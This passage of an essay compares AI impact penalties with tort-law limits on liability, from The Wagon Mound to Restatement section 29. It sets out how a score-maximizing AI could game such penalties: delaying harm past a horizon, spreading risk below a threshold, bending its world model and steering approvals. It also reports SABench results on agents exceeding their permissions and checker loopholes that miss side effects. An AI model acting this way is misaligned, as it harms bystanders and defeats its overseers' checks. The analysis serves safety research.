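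In the Sushi and Vase worlds, a badly chosen baseline did worse than no penalty. The robot with no penalty usually left the sushi alone, but the starting-state baseline gave it a reason to take the dish. Only the stepwise baseline did well in all three worlds with these settings. The inaction baseline also did well in all three when γᵣ was 1, because taking the vase off the belt was then reversible and carried no penalty for the robot to undo.

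These are best-case results. For each penalty, the researchers tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on a measure of what they wanted, which the robot never saw. They also gave the robot a perfect simulator for predicting what would happen if it did nothing. The exact method compares every pair of states, so they said it would be impractical in environments much more complex than a gridworld.

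The experiments provide little evidence about delay. None of the three worlds rewarded the robot for starting something that would do harm later, so they did not test the rollouts very hard.

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues found a case in which rollouts fail. A robot has to open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The rollout at the moment of opening predicts the broken vase, and the robot is penalized. Once the robot is outside, the stepwise baseline is a world in which it does nothing, the door stays open and the vase breaks. Leaving the door open now adds no penalty, and closing it does not cancel the earlier one, so the robot leaves it open.

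Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended running the baseline from the start of the episode. In that baseline the door was never opened and the vase is whole, so the robot has a reason to close the door. But this is the inaction baseline, which can again lead the robot to return the rescued vase to the belt. Lindner and colleagues concluded that no existing baseline allows useful undoing while preventing the harmful kind. Researchers have continued to use the stepwise baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) adopts it because it does not penalize one action several times or penalize doing nothing.

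Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, discuss a compromise in which the system plans a fixed number of steps and compares the whole plan with doing nothing for that long. The robot would then close the door, since the same plan covers both the door and the vase. It might still undo some useful work within that period, but they consider this less serious than undoing changes made long ago, which other people may have come to rely on. The compromise does not address harm that occurs after the period ends.

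### Delaying harm past the line

A system that can choose when a harm arrives can exploit any time limit. Suppose again that a careful plan is worth 9 points and a reckless plan is worth 10, and that the reckless plan causes a harm of 100. With λ = 1, the careful plan always scores 9, while the reckless plan's score depends on when the harm arrives.

| Harm arrives at step | 20-step rollout, no discounting | γ = 0.95, no fixed end | γ = 0.99, no fixed end |
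|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −90 | −49.9 | −80.4 |
| 21 | 10 | −24.1 | −71.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 9.4 | −26.6 |
| 500 | 10 | 10.0 | 9.3 |

With a 20-step rollout, the system prefers the reckless plan as soon as the harm moves to step 21. It would prefer that plan even if arranging the delay reduced the reward by half a point, because 9.5 is still more than 9. With discounting, the harm must be delayed by 90 steps at γ = 0.95 or 459 steps at γ = 0.99. This requires no intent to deceive, because the system searches for the highest-scoring plan, and delaying the harm long enough raises a plan's score.

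A weak system may never find such a plan, because it cannot control when the harm arrives or predict that far ahead. As with saturation, the flaw may therefore not show up in testing. Delay gives people time to notice the danger and prevent it, but this helps only if they know where to look, and the penalty gives the system no reason to tell them.

A short horizon can change what a system does even without deliberate delay. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) studied an automated moderator that predicts the effects of its actions on an online platform. With a horizon of zero or one step, bans made up a substantial share of its early actions. With a horizon of 50 or 100 steps, it mostly removed posts instead, because its predictions then included the lasting damage that bans did to activity and engagement.

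A longer horizon brings back the problem that the cutoff was meant to solve. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's example of an AI system that realizes it has slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial by comparison. A limit of a thousand years would exclude the orbits but include a thousand years of altered weather. A limit of a few days would exclude most of the altered weather, but also the poison in the groundwater. No single limit includes the poison and excludes the weather, because the harmless changes come first.

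### Where the length comes from

Once a designer has chosen a time limit, a computer can apply it without any information about what people care about, so the limit is value-agnostic in that sense. Counting to 20 steps, or multiplying by 0.99, works the same way whether the next event is a broken vase or a gust of wind. The designer has to justify the choice of 20 or 0.99 separately.

A limit could come from the accuracy of the system's predictions. *MAGIC* (2026) trained teams of AI agents in a game and varied how long rewards took to arrive. With no added delay, the agents won most often when they simulated 3 steps ahead (83.4% of games). With a delay of 4 steps, simulating 8 steps ahead worked best. With a delay of 12, simulating 8 steps ahead won 39.5% of games and simulating 10 won only 31.2%, because errors in the simulation had built up. The best horizon therefore depended on both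 how late the consequences came and how far ahead the agents could predict. The experiment tested winning a game, not avoiding side effects, but a penalty that relies on simulated futures faces the same limit.

People can also set the length by agreement. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes pricing AI agents' actions as an insurer might. It assumes a fixed horizon and counts a change as a side effect only if the change affects something listed in a contract, such as a financial ledger or a database, and the agent cannot undo it within the contract's limits on time and cost. The rule is easy to apply, but only because the parties have already decided what deserves protection.

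Judge Hunt drew his line by judging who could insure against fire and how much a railroad could afford to pay. A line based on prediction error avoids that kind of judgment, but it also takes no account of how bad the excluded harms are. A designer who extends the limit to thirty years because poison can take that long to reach a well has judged that the poisoning matters, even though a computer can still apply the limit mechanically.

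## Limits by foreseeability

A foreseeability limit counts the consequences that somebody could have predicted, however remote, and leaves out the rest. A system that knows some chemistry can predict that a poison will reach a well in thirty years, but it cannot predict which county next year's storm will hit because a robot moved today. Foreseeability therefore makes it easier to include the poisoned groundwater while leaving out the altered weather. A time limit cannot do this, because any period long enough to include the groundwater also includes the storm.

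### From direct to foreseeable harm

English judges first tried limiting liability by directness instead of foreseeability. In *Re Polemis* (1921), dockworkers handling a ship's cargo carelessly let a rope knock a board into the hold. The falling board caused a spark that lit petrol vapor, and the fire destroyed the ship. Arbitrators found that a careful person might have expected some damage from a falling board, but not a spark. The Court of Appeal still made the ship's charterers, who were legally responsible for the dockworkers, pay for the whole ship. It held that foresight only decided whether someone had been careless, and that a careless person owed compensation for every direct consequence.

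That rule lasted until 1961, when the Privy Council, a London court that then heard appeals from Australia, decided *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd*, known as *The Wagon Mound* after the ship involved. The ship had spilled furnace oil in Sydney Harbour, and the oil drifted to a wharf where Morts Dock's workers were welding. The oil caught fire and badly damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the people responsible for the spill did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that furnace oil would burn on water. This finding was supported by Morts Dock's own insistence at trial that the ship must have spilled petrol, since furnace oil would not have caught fire.

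The oil had also congealed on the company's slipways and interfered with their use. The company claimed nothing for this small loss, but under *Polemis* the loss could make the defendants liable for the fire as well. The Australian judges felt bound by *Polemis* and decided for Morts Dock.

The Privy Council reversed them. Viscount Simonds thought it unjust that a slight act of carelessness, causing trivial foreseeable damage, should make a person liable for every consequence, however grave. He imagined a careless act that causes the same unforeseeable damage to A and C, and also causes A some minor foreseeable damage. Under *Polemis*, A could recover for the unforeseeable damage but C could not.

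He also objected that nobody could say what "direct" meant. The House of Lords had once confined *Polemis* to "immediate physical consequences", and he could not see why the line should fall there. He rejected hindsight as the test because "after the event even a fool is wise". The law already judged carelessness by what a reasonable person would foresee, and he saw no reason to judge compensation by anything else.

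The new test could also extend liability. Simonds wrote that a person who could foresee the intervening events should not escape liability because the damage was indirect. Liability would therefore cover a foreseeable poisoning thirty years later but not an unforeseeable fire the same afternoon.

### Kind, manner and extent

The Privy Council asked whether a reasonable person should have foreseen damage of the same kind. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords had to decide how much a person must foresee. In November 1958, Post Office workers in Edinburgh took a tea break and left a nine-foot-deep manhole open under a tent surrounded by lit paraffin lamps. Two boys aged eight and ten went in to explore. The younger boy tripped over a lamp, which fell into the hole and broke. Some of the paraffin vaporized and exploded, sending flames thirty feet up, and the boy fell into the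 hole and was severely burned.

The Scottish judges dismissed his claim because nobody would have expected a paraffin lamp to explode. All five Lords disagreed. Lord Reid said that defendants are liable even if the damage is much greater than they could have foreseen, and escape liability only if it differs in kind. He said the exact way the accident happened did not matter either, because the lamp was a known danger that had "behaved in an unpredictable way". He contrasted this with an older case in which visitors spilled a tea urn over some children. If the ceiling had fallen and upset the urn, he thought, the owners would not have been liable for failing to move the children.

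The rule about extent also covers unusually fragile victims. A person who carelessly hits someone with a thin skull must pay for the fracture, even if the same blow would only have bruised most people. In *Smith v Leech Brain & Co.* (1962), molten metal burned a worker's lip, and the burn set off a cancer that killed him. His employer had to pay for his death because it should have foreseen the burn.

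The foreseeability limit depends on how judges describe the kind of harm. The accident in Edinburgh was foreseeable if described as a burn, but not if described as an explosion. According to *Remoteness of Damages*, a law review note on the case, counsel for the Post Office admitted that minor burns were foreseeable but argued that a thirty-foot flame was different in kind. Lord Jenkins found the distinction too fine. It would let a boy recover if he spilled a lamp and set his clothes alight, but not if the lamp exploded in his face. Lord Guest considered an explosion just one way paraffin can burn someone.

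The table gives four descriptions of the accident, with invented probabilities that each would come true during an unguarded tea break.

| Description | Probability |
|---|---|
| A child gets hurt at the site | 1 in 100 |
| A lamp burns a child | 1 in 1,000 |
| Paraffin vapor explodes and burns a child | 1 in 1 million |
| Paraffin vapor explodes in a thirty-foot flame and burns a boy of eight | 1 in 100 million |

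A more detailed description can never be more probable than a broader one that includes it. If "foreseeable" means a probability of at least 1 in 10,000, the boy wins under the first two descriptions and loses under the other two. Changing the level of detail can therefore make almost any accident foreseeable or unforeseeable.

English judges soon chose the narrower description in a similar case. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a factory worker knocked an asbestos cement cover into a vat of extremely hot liquid. The cover reacted with the liquid, which nobody then suspected it could do, and the eruption injured a man nearby. A splash from the falling cover could also have burned him, and the Court of Appeal accepted that a splash was foreseeable. But it treated the eruption as a different kind of accident, so the injured man lost. He would probably have won if the judges had asked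 only whether hot liquid might burn someone, as Lord Guest had asked about paraffin.

### Section 30

Section 30 of the Third Restatement limits liability without mentioning foresight. It excludes harms that the wrongful part of a person's conduct does not generally make more likely. In the Pennsylvania case *Berry v. Sugar Notch Borough* (1899), a tree fell on a streetcar that was going faster than the law allowed. The driver sued the town, which argued that he would have been somewhere else if he had kept to the limit. This was true, but the court treated it as chance and let him recover. The case fits section 30 because speeding does not generally make a streetcar more likely to be hit by a falling tree.

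Because of the word "generally," the result again depends on how a judge describes the facts. Speeding did make the accident more likely for a streetcar exactly that far from that tree a minute before it fell. Section 30 requires judges to ignore such details, but it does not list the details they may keep. A driver who speeds along a road lined with rotten trees during a storm spends less time under them, so a judge who keeps the storm and the trees might conclude that speeding made the driver safer.

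### Comparing predicted futures

Section 30 compares the probability of a harm with and without the wrongful conduct. Some impact measures make much the same comparison with and without the AI system. Armstrong's 2012 proposal compares probabilities with and without a second system, which a random event might erase. Armstrong and Levinstein make the comparison for a single system, which might stay switched off if a signal fails.

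In one of their examples, the system makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. He eats apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob partly for that reason, and Alice wins. The breakfast changed the result, but many other small things could have done the same, and nobody could have predicted which candidate this one would help. Alice was about as likely to win whether or not the system was on, so its predicted impact was small.

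Armstrong noted in *The mathematics of reduced impact* that the order of the calculation matters. Suppose a hurricane will hit one of ten counties, and the air that a robot stirs may change which one. Each county has a 10% chance of being hit whether the robot is on or off, so subtracting one set of probabilities from the other gives zero for every county. But a system that estimates how often the outcomes would differ could find that the hurricane hits a different county 90% of the time, and give the robot a large penalty for stirring the air.

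Subtracting the probabilities also catches a system that causes a storm on purpose. If the system steers a hurricane toward one county and raises that county's chance of being hit from 10% to 95%, the difference is 0.85. This improves on a penalty for moving air, which would be about the same for accidental and deliberate storms. Armstrong and Levinstein regard the system's inability to predict chaotic events as useful because it helps separate small accidental effects from large deliberate ones.

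People disagree about whether such a comparison measures causation. *Does butterfly affect?*, a forum post by a complexity researcher, argues that a butterfly does not cause a hurricane in any reasonable sense, because the effect of its wings is no larger than the noise that constantly disturbs the atmosphere. A commenter replied that the usual counterfactual test removes the butterfly and holds everything else fixed, and that by this test a wingbeat may well send a hurricane to Florida instead of Mexico. This is in effect the "but for" test, which the streetcar driver's speeding also met. The post's own test is whether the butterfly makes the hurricane more likely, which is closer to section 30.

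### Choosing the variables

Armstrong and Levinstein also group similar futures, as Armstrong did in 2012, and call this step coarse-graining. The groups depend on variables such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the speed at which Jupiter's moon Io rotates. One version of the penalty is

R = the largest value, over all groups, of |P(group, system on) − P(group, system off)|.

The variables need not matter to anyone, but the designer wants millions or billions of them, varied enough that a system could not gain much power without disturbing some. The designer must leave out variables tied too closely to the system, such as its own electricity use, but can include the whole county's electricity use if the system's share is too small to notice.

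Armstrong and Levinstein also propose a measure based on detection. If no trace remains of someone who lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had very little impact. The system could therefore estimate how much information about the world, perhaps fifty years from now, an ideal observer would need to conclude, at odds of ten to one, that the system had been on. The more information the observer would need, the smaller the impact.

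A designer who groups futures has to choose how finely to describe the world, as the judges did in *Hughes*. Ten yes-or-no variables, each equally likely to go either way if the system is off, define 1,024 groups. If the system takes control of all ten and fixes their values, one group goes from a probability of about 0.001 to 1, so R is about 0.999. If the designer adds ten more such variables, which the system leaves alone, 1,024 groups remain possible after the takeover, each with a probability of about 0.001, so R is also about 0.001. The same takeover receives about a thousandth of the penalty because the designer described the world in more detail.

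Armstrong and Levinstein expected additional variables to make a system harder for an AI to outwit, because the AI would have to satisfy every constraint at once. Their formula doesn't require this, because it uses only the group whose probability changed most. They allow for softer versions, and adding up the differences over all the groups, as Armstrong suggested in 2012, solves this problem. Half of that sum is about 0.999 with either ten or twenty variables.

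A sum still cannot detect a change that none of the variables records. Armstrong warned in 2012 that the measurements might group together worlds that people would find very different, or separate worlds that they would consider virtually identical.

### The poison objection

If a penalty counts only predictable effects, a system might be free to release a poison as long as nobody could predict whom it would hurt. Suppose the poison gives each of 10 million people an independent one-in-a-million risk of death, so about 10 deaths are expected, and the penalty ignores any change in probability smaller than 0.001. The penalty would ignore the poison if the designer chose to track each person's death separately, but would count it if the designer chose to track whether anyone dies.

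| Variable | Probability without poison | Probability with poison | Difference | Counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A particular resident dies of the poison | 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | No |
| At least one resident dies of the poison | 0 | 0.99995 | 0.99995 | Yes |
| Total deaths this year are above average | 0.5 | 0.5008 | 0.0008 | No |

The last row uses assumed figures of about 100,000 deaths among the residents in an average year and a typical variation of about 5,000, so ten more deaths would be too few to distinguish from ordinary variation.

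With one variable per resident, the penalty counts none of the 10 expected deaths. It also would not count a stronger poison that kept each resident's risk just below 0.001, which would be expected to kill almost 10,000 people. A system that maximizes its score would have a reason to spread risk thinly across many people instead of concentrating it on a few.

Judges avoid this by not asking which victim a defendant could foresee. It was enough that the Post Office workers could foresee some child getting burned. A designer can copy the judges by using the variable in the second row, but only after thinking of this particular poison, and impact penalties were supposed to spare designers from listing harms in advance.

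If the system predicted perfectly, removing the threshold would also solve the problem here. The penalty could add up every resident's extra risk of death, however small, and arrive at 10. The altered weather would still cancel out, because as far as the system can tell, it makes no resident more likely to die. But no system predicts perfectly. If it tracks a billion variables and its estimate of each difference is off by one in a million, the errors can add up to 1,000, a hundred times the penalty for the poison. A threshold removes those errors, but it also removes the penalty for the poison. A designer could greatly reduce the errors by tracking only deaths, but would then have decided that deaths are what matters.

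### Better predictions

A foreseeability limit also shifts as a system's predictions improve. Another commenter on *Does butterfly affect?* argued that "noise" is only a name for small effects that somebody lacks the knowledge or computing power to calculate. A weather model far better than any that exists might predict that one wingbeat makes a tornado more likely. Similarly, a more capable system might work out that a robot's movements raise one county's chance of a hurricane from 10% to 40%. The robot would then be penalized for movements that previously carried no penalty, and if the system could predict enough such effects, the penalty could saturate again.

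Naiff and Goel call this part of the difficulty the world-model problem. The system calculates both the baseline and its impact from its imperfect picture of the world, so its idea of a small impact may drift away from what people mean by the term as it learns. They compare this to a person who loses religious faith and no longer thinks private blasphemy has serious consequences. They also warn that the system has an incentive to alter its picture of the world so that its plans appear to have little impact. They found little research on how either problem affects low-impact systems.

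What the law treats as foreseeable also expands as knowledge improves. A shipowner today could hardly claim not to know that furnace oil can burn on water. But the law asks what a reasonable person would have foreseen, so a defendant usually gains nothing by failing to find out. A penalty based on the system's own predictions has no such standard, and a threshold can even favor actions the system understands less well. Suppose a system can clean a machine with either of two solvents. It has studied the first, which has a 2% chance of killing the fish in a nearby river. It has not studied the second, which might do any of a thousand equally serious kinds of damage, each with a probability of 0.05%. The expected number of such harms is 0.02 for the first solvent and 0.5 for the second. If the penalty has a separate variable for each kind of damage and ignores probabilities below 0.1%, it counts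 the fish and none of the thousand other harms, so the system uses the solvent it has not studied.

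## Limits by the kind of risk

The Third Restatement limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless, so it can exclude a foreseeable harm. For example, a man who carelessly hands a child a loaded shotgun is not liable if she drops it and breaks her toe, even though that accident is easy to predict.

### How section 29 works

Under the harm-within-the-risk test in Section 29 of the Restatement, judges and juries first list the risks that made the conduct wrongful, then ask whether the harm came from one of them.

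In an example from the Restatement, a hunter named Richard stops at a friend's house on his way home and hands his loaded shotgun to the friend's nine-year-old daughter, Kim, who drops it and breaks her toe. Richard was careless because Kim might have shot somebody, not because she might drop the gun, which was not especially heavy or awkward. His act is a factual cause of the injury, since her toe would not have broken if he had kept the gun, but he is not liable for it. He would have been liable if the gun had gone off when it landed and wounded her.

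Some invented probabilities show what the test does.

| Harm to Kim | Richard keeps the gun | Richard hands over an unloaded gun | Richard hands over the loaded gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken toe | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| Gunshot wound | 0 | 0 | 1% |

If a judge compares the loaded gun with no gun, as the "but for" test does, Richard raised the chance of both harms. If the judge compares it with an unloaded gun, Richard raised only the chance of a gunshot wound, which is the harm section 29 covers. The section 29 test therefore works much like a change of baseline, from doing nothing to doing the same thing without the feature that made it wrong.

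For careless conduct, this test and a foreseeability test usually give the same answer, because people are careless only toward dangers they could have foreseen. They give different answers when a harm was foreseeable but was not a reason to object to the conduct, as with Kim's toe.

The reason for a prohibition is easiest to find when the prohibition is in a statute. North Carolina law allows the sale of gasoline only in approved, labeled containers. In *Al-Hourani v. Ashley* (1997), which Open Casebook reprints, a seller had allegedly put gasoline into an antifreeze container, and two men used the gasoline to burn a man. The state's Court of Appeals dismissed the claim against the seller. It held that the container rules were designed to prevent injuries from badly stored fuel, not to protect people from crime. The court also treated the attack as an unforeseeable intervening act. Section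 34 of the Third Restatement applies the same risk test to intervening acts.

Iowa's Supreme Court adopted section 29 in *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (2009). A couple had taken a trampoline apart and left the pieces unsecured in their yard near a road. A few weeks later a storm blew the top onto the road, and a driver swerved to avoid it and crashed. The trial judge had ruled for the couple without a trial. The Supreme Court sent the case back because a jury could find that the danger to drivers was one of the reasons for tying the pieces down. According to Open Casebook, many American judges and lawyers still use the term "proximate cause."

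Critics object that a court can reach either result by describing the risk broadly or narrowly, as the judges did with the paraffin lamp in *Hughes*. If the risk of giving Kim a gun is described as "the gun will injure her", Richard is liable for her injured toe. The Restatement's commentary leaves such cases to the jury's common sense.

### Intentional and reckless harm

Section 33 extends liability for people who cause harm intentionally or recklessly. Someone who intentionally causes a harm is liable for it even if it was unlikely. If Richard had handed over the gun hoping that Kim would drop it on her foot, he would be liable for the injury to her toe. For the other harms that Grady mentioned, judges weigh how blameworthy the person was, how serious a harm he intended or threatened, and how far he departed from proper care.

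The same limit as in section 30 protects even these wrongdoers. Suppose a man punches a traveler, who therefore misses his train and takes the next one, which derails. The man must pay for the bruises but not for the injuries from the derailment, because punches do not make derailments more likely.

By analogy with section 33, a penalty should reach further when an AI system predicted a harm and accepted it than when its prediction was wrong. But if a designer counts predicted effects over a longer range than unpredicted ones, the system again has a reason to prefer actions it has not studied, such as using the untested solvent.

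### When a risk has played out

Richard Wright, a law professor, doubts that section 29's test describes what courts do. Wright (2003), in *The Grounds and Extent of Legal Responsibility*, starts from the principle that "the reasons for creating liability should also govern the extent of that liability". He finds three main limits in the cases:

- The harm would have happened anyway, without any wrongful conduct.
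- A superseding cause, meaning a later event that ends the earlier person's liability, produced the harm.
- The harm was not part of the "realization and playing out" of a foreseeable risk that made the conduct wrongful, or it came after the resulting hazards had dissipated.

Wright calls the last of these the risk playout limit. Suppose Kim had fired the gun, the shot had cut a gas pipe, and the house had burned down an hour later. A court that required the harm to match the risk might excuse Richard, because the risk was a shooting and the harm was a fire. Under Wright's definition he seems liable, because the risk that made his conduct careless came about when Kim fired, and the shot created the hazard of leaking gas. If a plumber slipped on the stairs a month later while replacing the pipe, Richard would owe the plumber nothing, because the hazard would be over.

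Wright says that court decisions fit his three limits rather than the strict match between harm and risk that the drafters of the Restatements have long tried to make the only limit. He wrote six years before Iowa adopted section 29, so his claim is about earlier cases.

Wright's limit, like a foreseeability limit, would count the poisoned groundwater but not the altered weather. Poison remains a hazard until it breaks down or somebody removes it, while nobody objects to a robot's movements because they might change where a storm goes. Wright's limit would also count a poison that spreads a tiny risk over many people, because the number of possible victims does not change the reason for prohibiting poisoning. But the limit works only because somebody has already identified poisoning as the danger.

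### What a penalty would have to copy

The steps of section 29 exclude nothing when a designer applies them to a general penalty on change. Tort law can limit liability according to the reason for a prohibition, but a general penalty counts an action as wrong simply because it changes the world. The risks that made the action wrong therefore include every change it could have caused, and whichever change occurred is always one of them.

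If designers justify penalizing change by saying that most arbitrary changes make things worse for people, the test would count only changes for the worse, and the system would need to know which changes those are.

In practice, designers who want a narrower penalty use a list in place of the missing reason. They may list protected variables, such as the vase or the customer database, and penalize only changes to those. Or they may whitelist the changes the system may make and penalize all others. If the designer forgets an item, the first method fails to penalize a harmful change, while the second penalizes an acceptable one.

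Suppose a system can make 1,000 kinds of change, 50 of them harmful. A list of protected variables that misses 5 harmful kinds lets those 5 through. A whitelist that omits 50 of the 950 harmless kinds blocks those 50 but lets nothing harmful through. If the system learns 100 new kinds of change, 10 of them harmful, and neither list is updated, the protected list lets 15 harmful kinds through. The whitelist still lets none through but blocks 140 harmless kinds. As a system grows more capable, a whitelist is therefore safer than a protected list but also more restrictive.

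Wright thinks that once a victim has shown that wrongful conduct hurt him, it would be reasonable to make the defendant prove that one of the limits applies. A whitelist likewise counts a change as a side effect unless somebody has already approved it.

A whitelist doesn't remove the need for a cutoff. If the penalty counts remote effects, every action produces changes that no designer would think to list, such as a forty-mile shift in next year's hurricane, and the penalty saturates again. The designer can avoid this by checking only what the system does directly, such as which files it edits and which messages it sends. The penalty then leaves out the altered weather, but it also leaves out a well poisoned by an approved action, such as emptying a tank.

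The remaining substitute is permission, which developers of AI agents (language models that act through software tools) now rely on most. Under this approach, a change is a side effect if the person who gave the task did not authorize it. The designer only has to know whether someone allowed the change, not why it would be harmful.

### The task's own consequences

Each of these limits must still let the AI do its task. Tort law avoids this problem because a person who does nothing wrong is usually not liable for the results. An impact penalty, however, also counts the changes that people asked for and the changes that follow from them. Jessica Taylor and colleagues called these later changes follow-on effects in a 2016 research agenda on advanced machine learning.

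In a standard example, people ask a system to paint all cars pink and expect owners to notice the new color. If the penalty counts the noticing, the system has a reason to prevent it, perhaps by interfering with people's eyesight. A designer might therefore exempt everything that follows from the finished task. But the system could then use pink paint made of tiny self-replicating machines, and their continued spread after the cars were painted would also be exempt.

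The table gives each plan an invented score at λ = 1. People noticing the color counts as 6 units of change, their blurred sight as 4, and the spread of the machines as 100. The self-replicating paint is quicker to apply, so it earns 21 points instead of 20.

| Plan | Nothing exempt | Everything that follows from the task exempt | Only typical consequences exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paint | 14 | 20 | 20 |
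| Ordinary paint, then blur people's sight | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Self-replicating paint | −85 | 21 | −79 |

With no exemption, the system blurs people's sight, and with a full exemption it releases the machines. It chooses ordinary paint only under the rule in the last column, which exempts a consequence if it follows from most ways of doing the task. That rule exempts people seeing that the car is pink, because nearly every way of painting it pink has that result, but it doesn't exempt a plague of machines, because very few ways start one.

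This rule appears to need no information about what people care about, but it fails for dangerous tasks. Suppose there are 100 ways to shut down a nuclear power plant, and 60 of them, such as cutting the power to the cooling pumps, release radiation. The release is a typical consequence, so the penalty does not cover it. People would want the system to use one of the other 40 ways.

The result also depends on how the designer counts the ways. Ordinary painting makes up nearly all of them if each shade of ordinary paint is a separate way, but if each possible design of self-replicating machine is also counted separately, the machines could outnumber the shades.

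A designer could instead reverse section 29 and exempt a change from the penalty only if it is one of the benefits that made the task worth doing. This test would exempt owners seeing pink cars but penalize the spread of the machines. But a cure for cancer also lowers the income of hospitals. Nobody wants a cure for that reason, though people accept the loss because they think the cure is worth it. The test would penalize the lost income, which would give the system a reason to keep the hospitals full.

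For a single task, the list of acceptable consequences may be short enough to write by hand. People who ask for a cancer cure can approve some effects in advance, such as patients feeling better, the population growing and hospitals earning less. Even if an impact measure cannot decide alone which other effects are acceptable, it could rank them by size so that people can review the largest ones before the system acts. However, a system that scores better when people approve more has an incentive to influence what they approve.

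### Counting unauthorized changes

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, which measures how often agents exceed their permission in 201 simulated office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of the changes the user has authorized. A program reads the record of what the agent did and flags every successful change that is not on the list. The only automatic exception is for marking a message as read while handling it.

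In one task, a user asks the agent to answer a client's urgent complaint about a software fault. The list allows only a reply to the client. Four of the eleven models tested also added a comment to an internal ticket about the same fault. A benchmark that scored only the reply would have recorded complete success.

Across 2,211 runs, the models achieved the user's goal 89.2% of the time and made an unauthorized change 15.2% of the time. Of the runs that achieved the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorized change. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Ambiguous requests caused the most trouble: in 38.8% of runs on ambiguous tasks, the model changed something without asking. For example, when a user asked the agent to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" and two emails fit the description, the agent was supposed to ask which one.

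The researchers acknowledge that their figures measure disobedience, not damage. The figures include whether an unauthorized change reached somebody outside the workspace, such as a customer, which happened in 7.6% of runs. SABench does not track consequences beyond that point. Its offices are simulated, so nobody acts on a misdirected email, and it does not estimate what might have happened if somebody had.

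The next table applies three limits to the complaint task. The last row is an invented consequence.

| Change | Penalty on all change | Protected list: customers' contracts | SABench's authorization list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent replies to the client | Counted | Not counted | Not counted |
| Agent comments on the internal ticket | Counted | Not counted | Counted |
| Client cancels its contract after reading a careless reply | Counted | Counted | Not counted |

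The lost contract is probably the worst of the three results, but the authorization list does not cover it because it follows from an authorized reply. The same gap appears when a user asks an agent to move a meeting that outside partners are due to attend. SABench counts a violation if the agent sends them new invitations without permission, but not if it sends nothing and they arrive at the wrong hour.

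People do not always agree about where permission ends. Three volunteers judged 106 of the changes without knowing the program's verdicts. They reached a clear majority on 78, and the program's verdict matched the majority's on 72 of those. They were split or unsure about the other 28. The rate of violations also depends on the policy, falling to 13.3% if agents may make any further change to an item they already have permission to edit.

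Stricter instructions reduced side effects but left more of the task undone, as a higher λ does in an impact penalty. The researchers told three models to ask before sending anything outside the workspace or changing an item that the user had not named. GPT-5.4's rate of unauthorized changes fell from 18.3% to 5.2% on a harder subset of the tasks, but the share of goals it achieved fell from 95.7% to 79.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the fewest violations in the main test, also asked needless questions most often.

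### What the checkers miss

Developers also train agents on benchmarks by rewarding the runs that a checking program accepts. If the checker overlooks a side effect, training does not penalize it, as if λ were zero. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) tested two widely used checkers by taking correct runs and adding or removing something by hand.

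One AppWorld task asks an agent to send payment requests to three coworkers who have not paid their share of a dinner. Abrich repeated the last request, so one coworker received two. The checker accepted the run because it matched each request to a person who owed money but did not count the requests. It also accepted a duplicate song in a music queue. Three published training methods use a task set that includes the dinner task, and all three would give full reward to the run with the duplicate request. Adding one line to each test to count the new items fixed the problem without rejecting any correct run.

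WorkArena, which tests agents on business forms, has a safeguard against unrequested changes. A script in the web page raises a flag when the agent fills in a field outside the task. But submitting the form loads a new page, which usually clears the flag. When the checker ran once after submission, it accepted all 36 altered forms. When it ran after every entry, it caught most of them but accepted all 8 runs in which the agent filled in an extra text or reference field last.

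Neither checker wrongly accepted a run with missing work or a wrong value. Abrich concludes that both reliably check whether the requested change happened, but not whether everything else stayed the same. He chose the alterations after reading the checkers' code, so the results show that the gaps exist, but not how often agents make errors that the checkers miss. He also runs a company that makes software for checking automated actions. Older AppWorld records do include 29 runs in which an agent sent the same payment request twice, but all 29 had failed the checker.

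Abrich suggests comparing the whole final database with the expected one, and possibly turning the difference into a penalty like those of Krakovna and Turner. Penalizing all change is much more practical here than in the physical world. A database has a limited number of records, and most of them stay the same unless somebody edits them, so the penalty does not saturate. A designer would still have to exempt details such as timestamps and allow for tasks with several correct results. The penalty also covers only changes inside the database. If the coworker pays both requests, the loss appears in her bank account, which the check does not cover.

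### Side effects in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. The October 2025 version lists controlling side effects among the ways to limit the damage from a model's mistakes (OpenAI, 2025). In a 2026 explanatory post, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says that agents should fill in missing details on their own "while carefully controlling real-world side effects".

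OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need good judgment in situations their instructions do not cover. The new version combines two of the limits that tort lawyers argue about. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the revision also gives clearer guidance on authorization.

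Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (2026) describes one of the new examples, in which the model must stay within its permission even when exceeding it would serve the user's interests. Before booking a business trip to London, the model proposes a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, and it may not exceed either.

OpenAI also moved "Control and communicate side effects" from a root-level principle, which only the Spec itself can set, to a user-level one, which users can explicitly override (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he passes on an AI model's opinion that it makes little practical difference. A user can sensibly waive protection for her own calendar. But the people a side effect reaches later, such as neighbors who drink from the well, are usually not the ones giving the instructions, so the limit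 on harm has to protect them.

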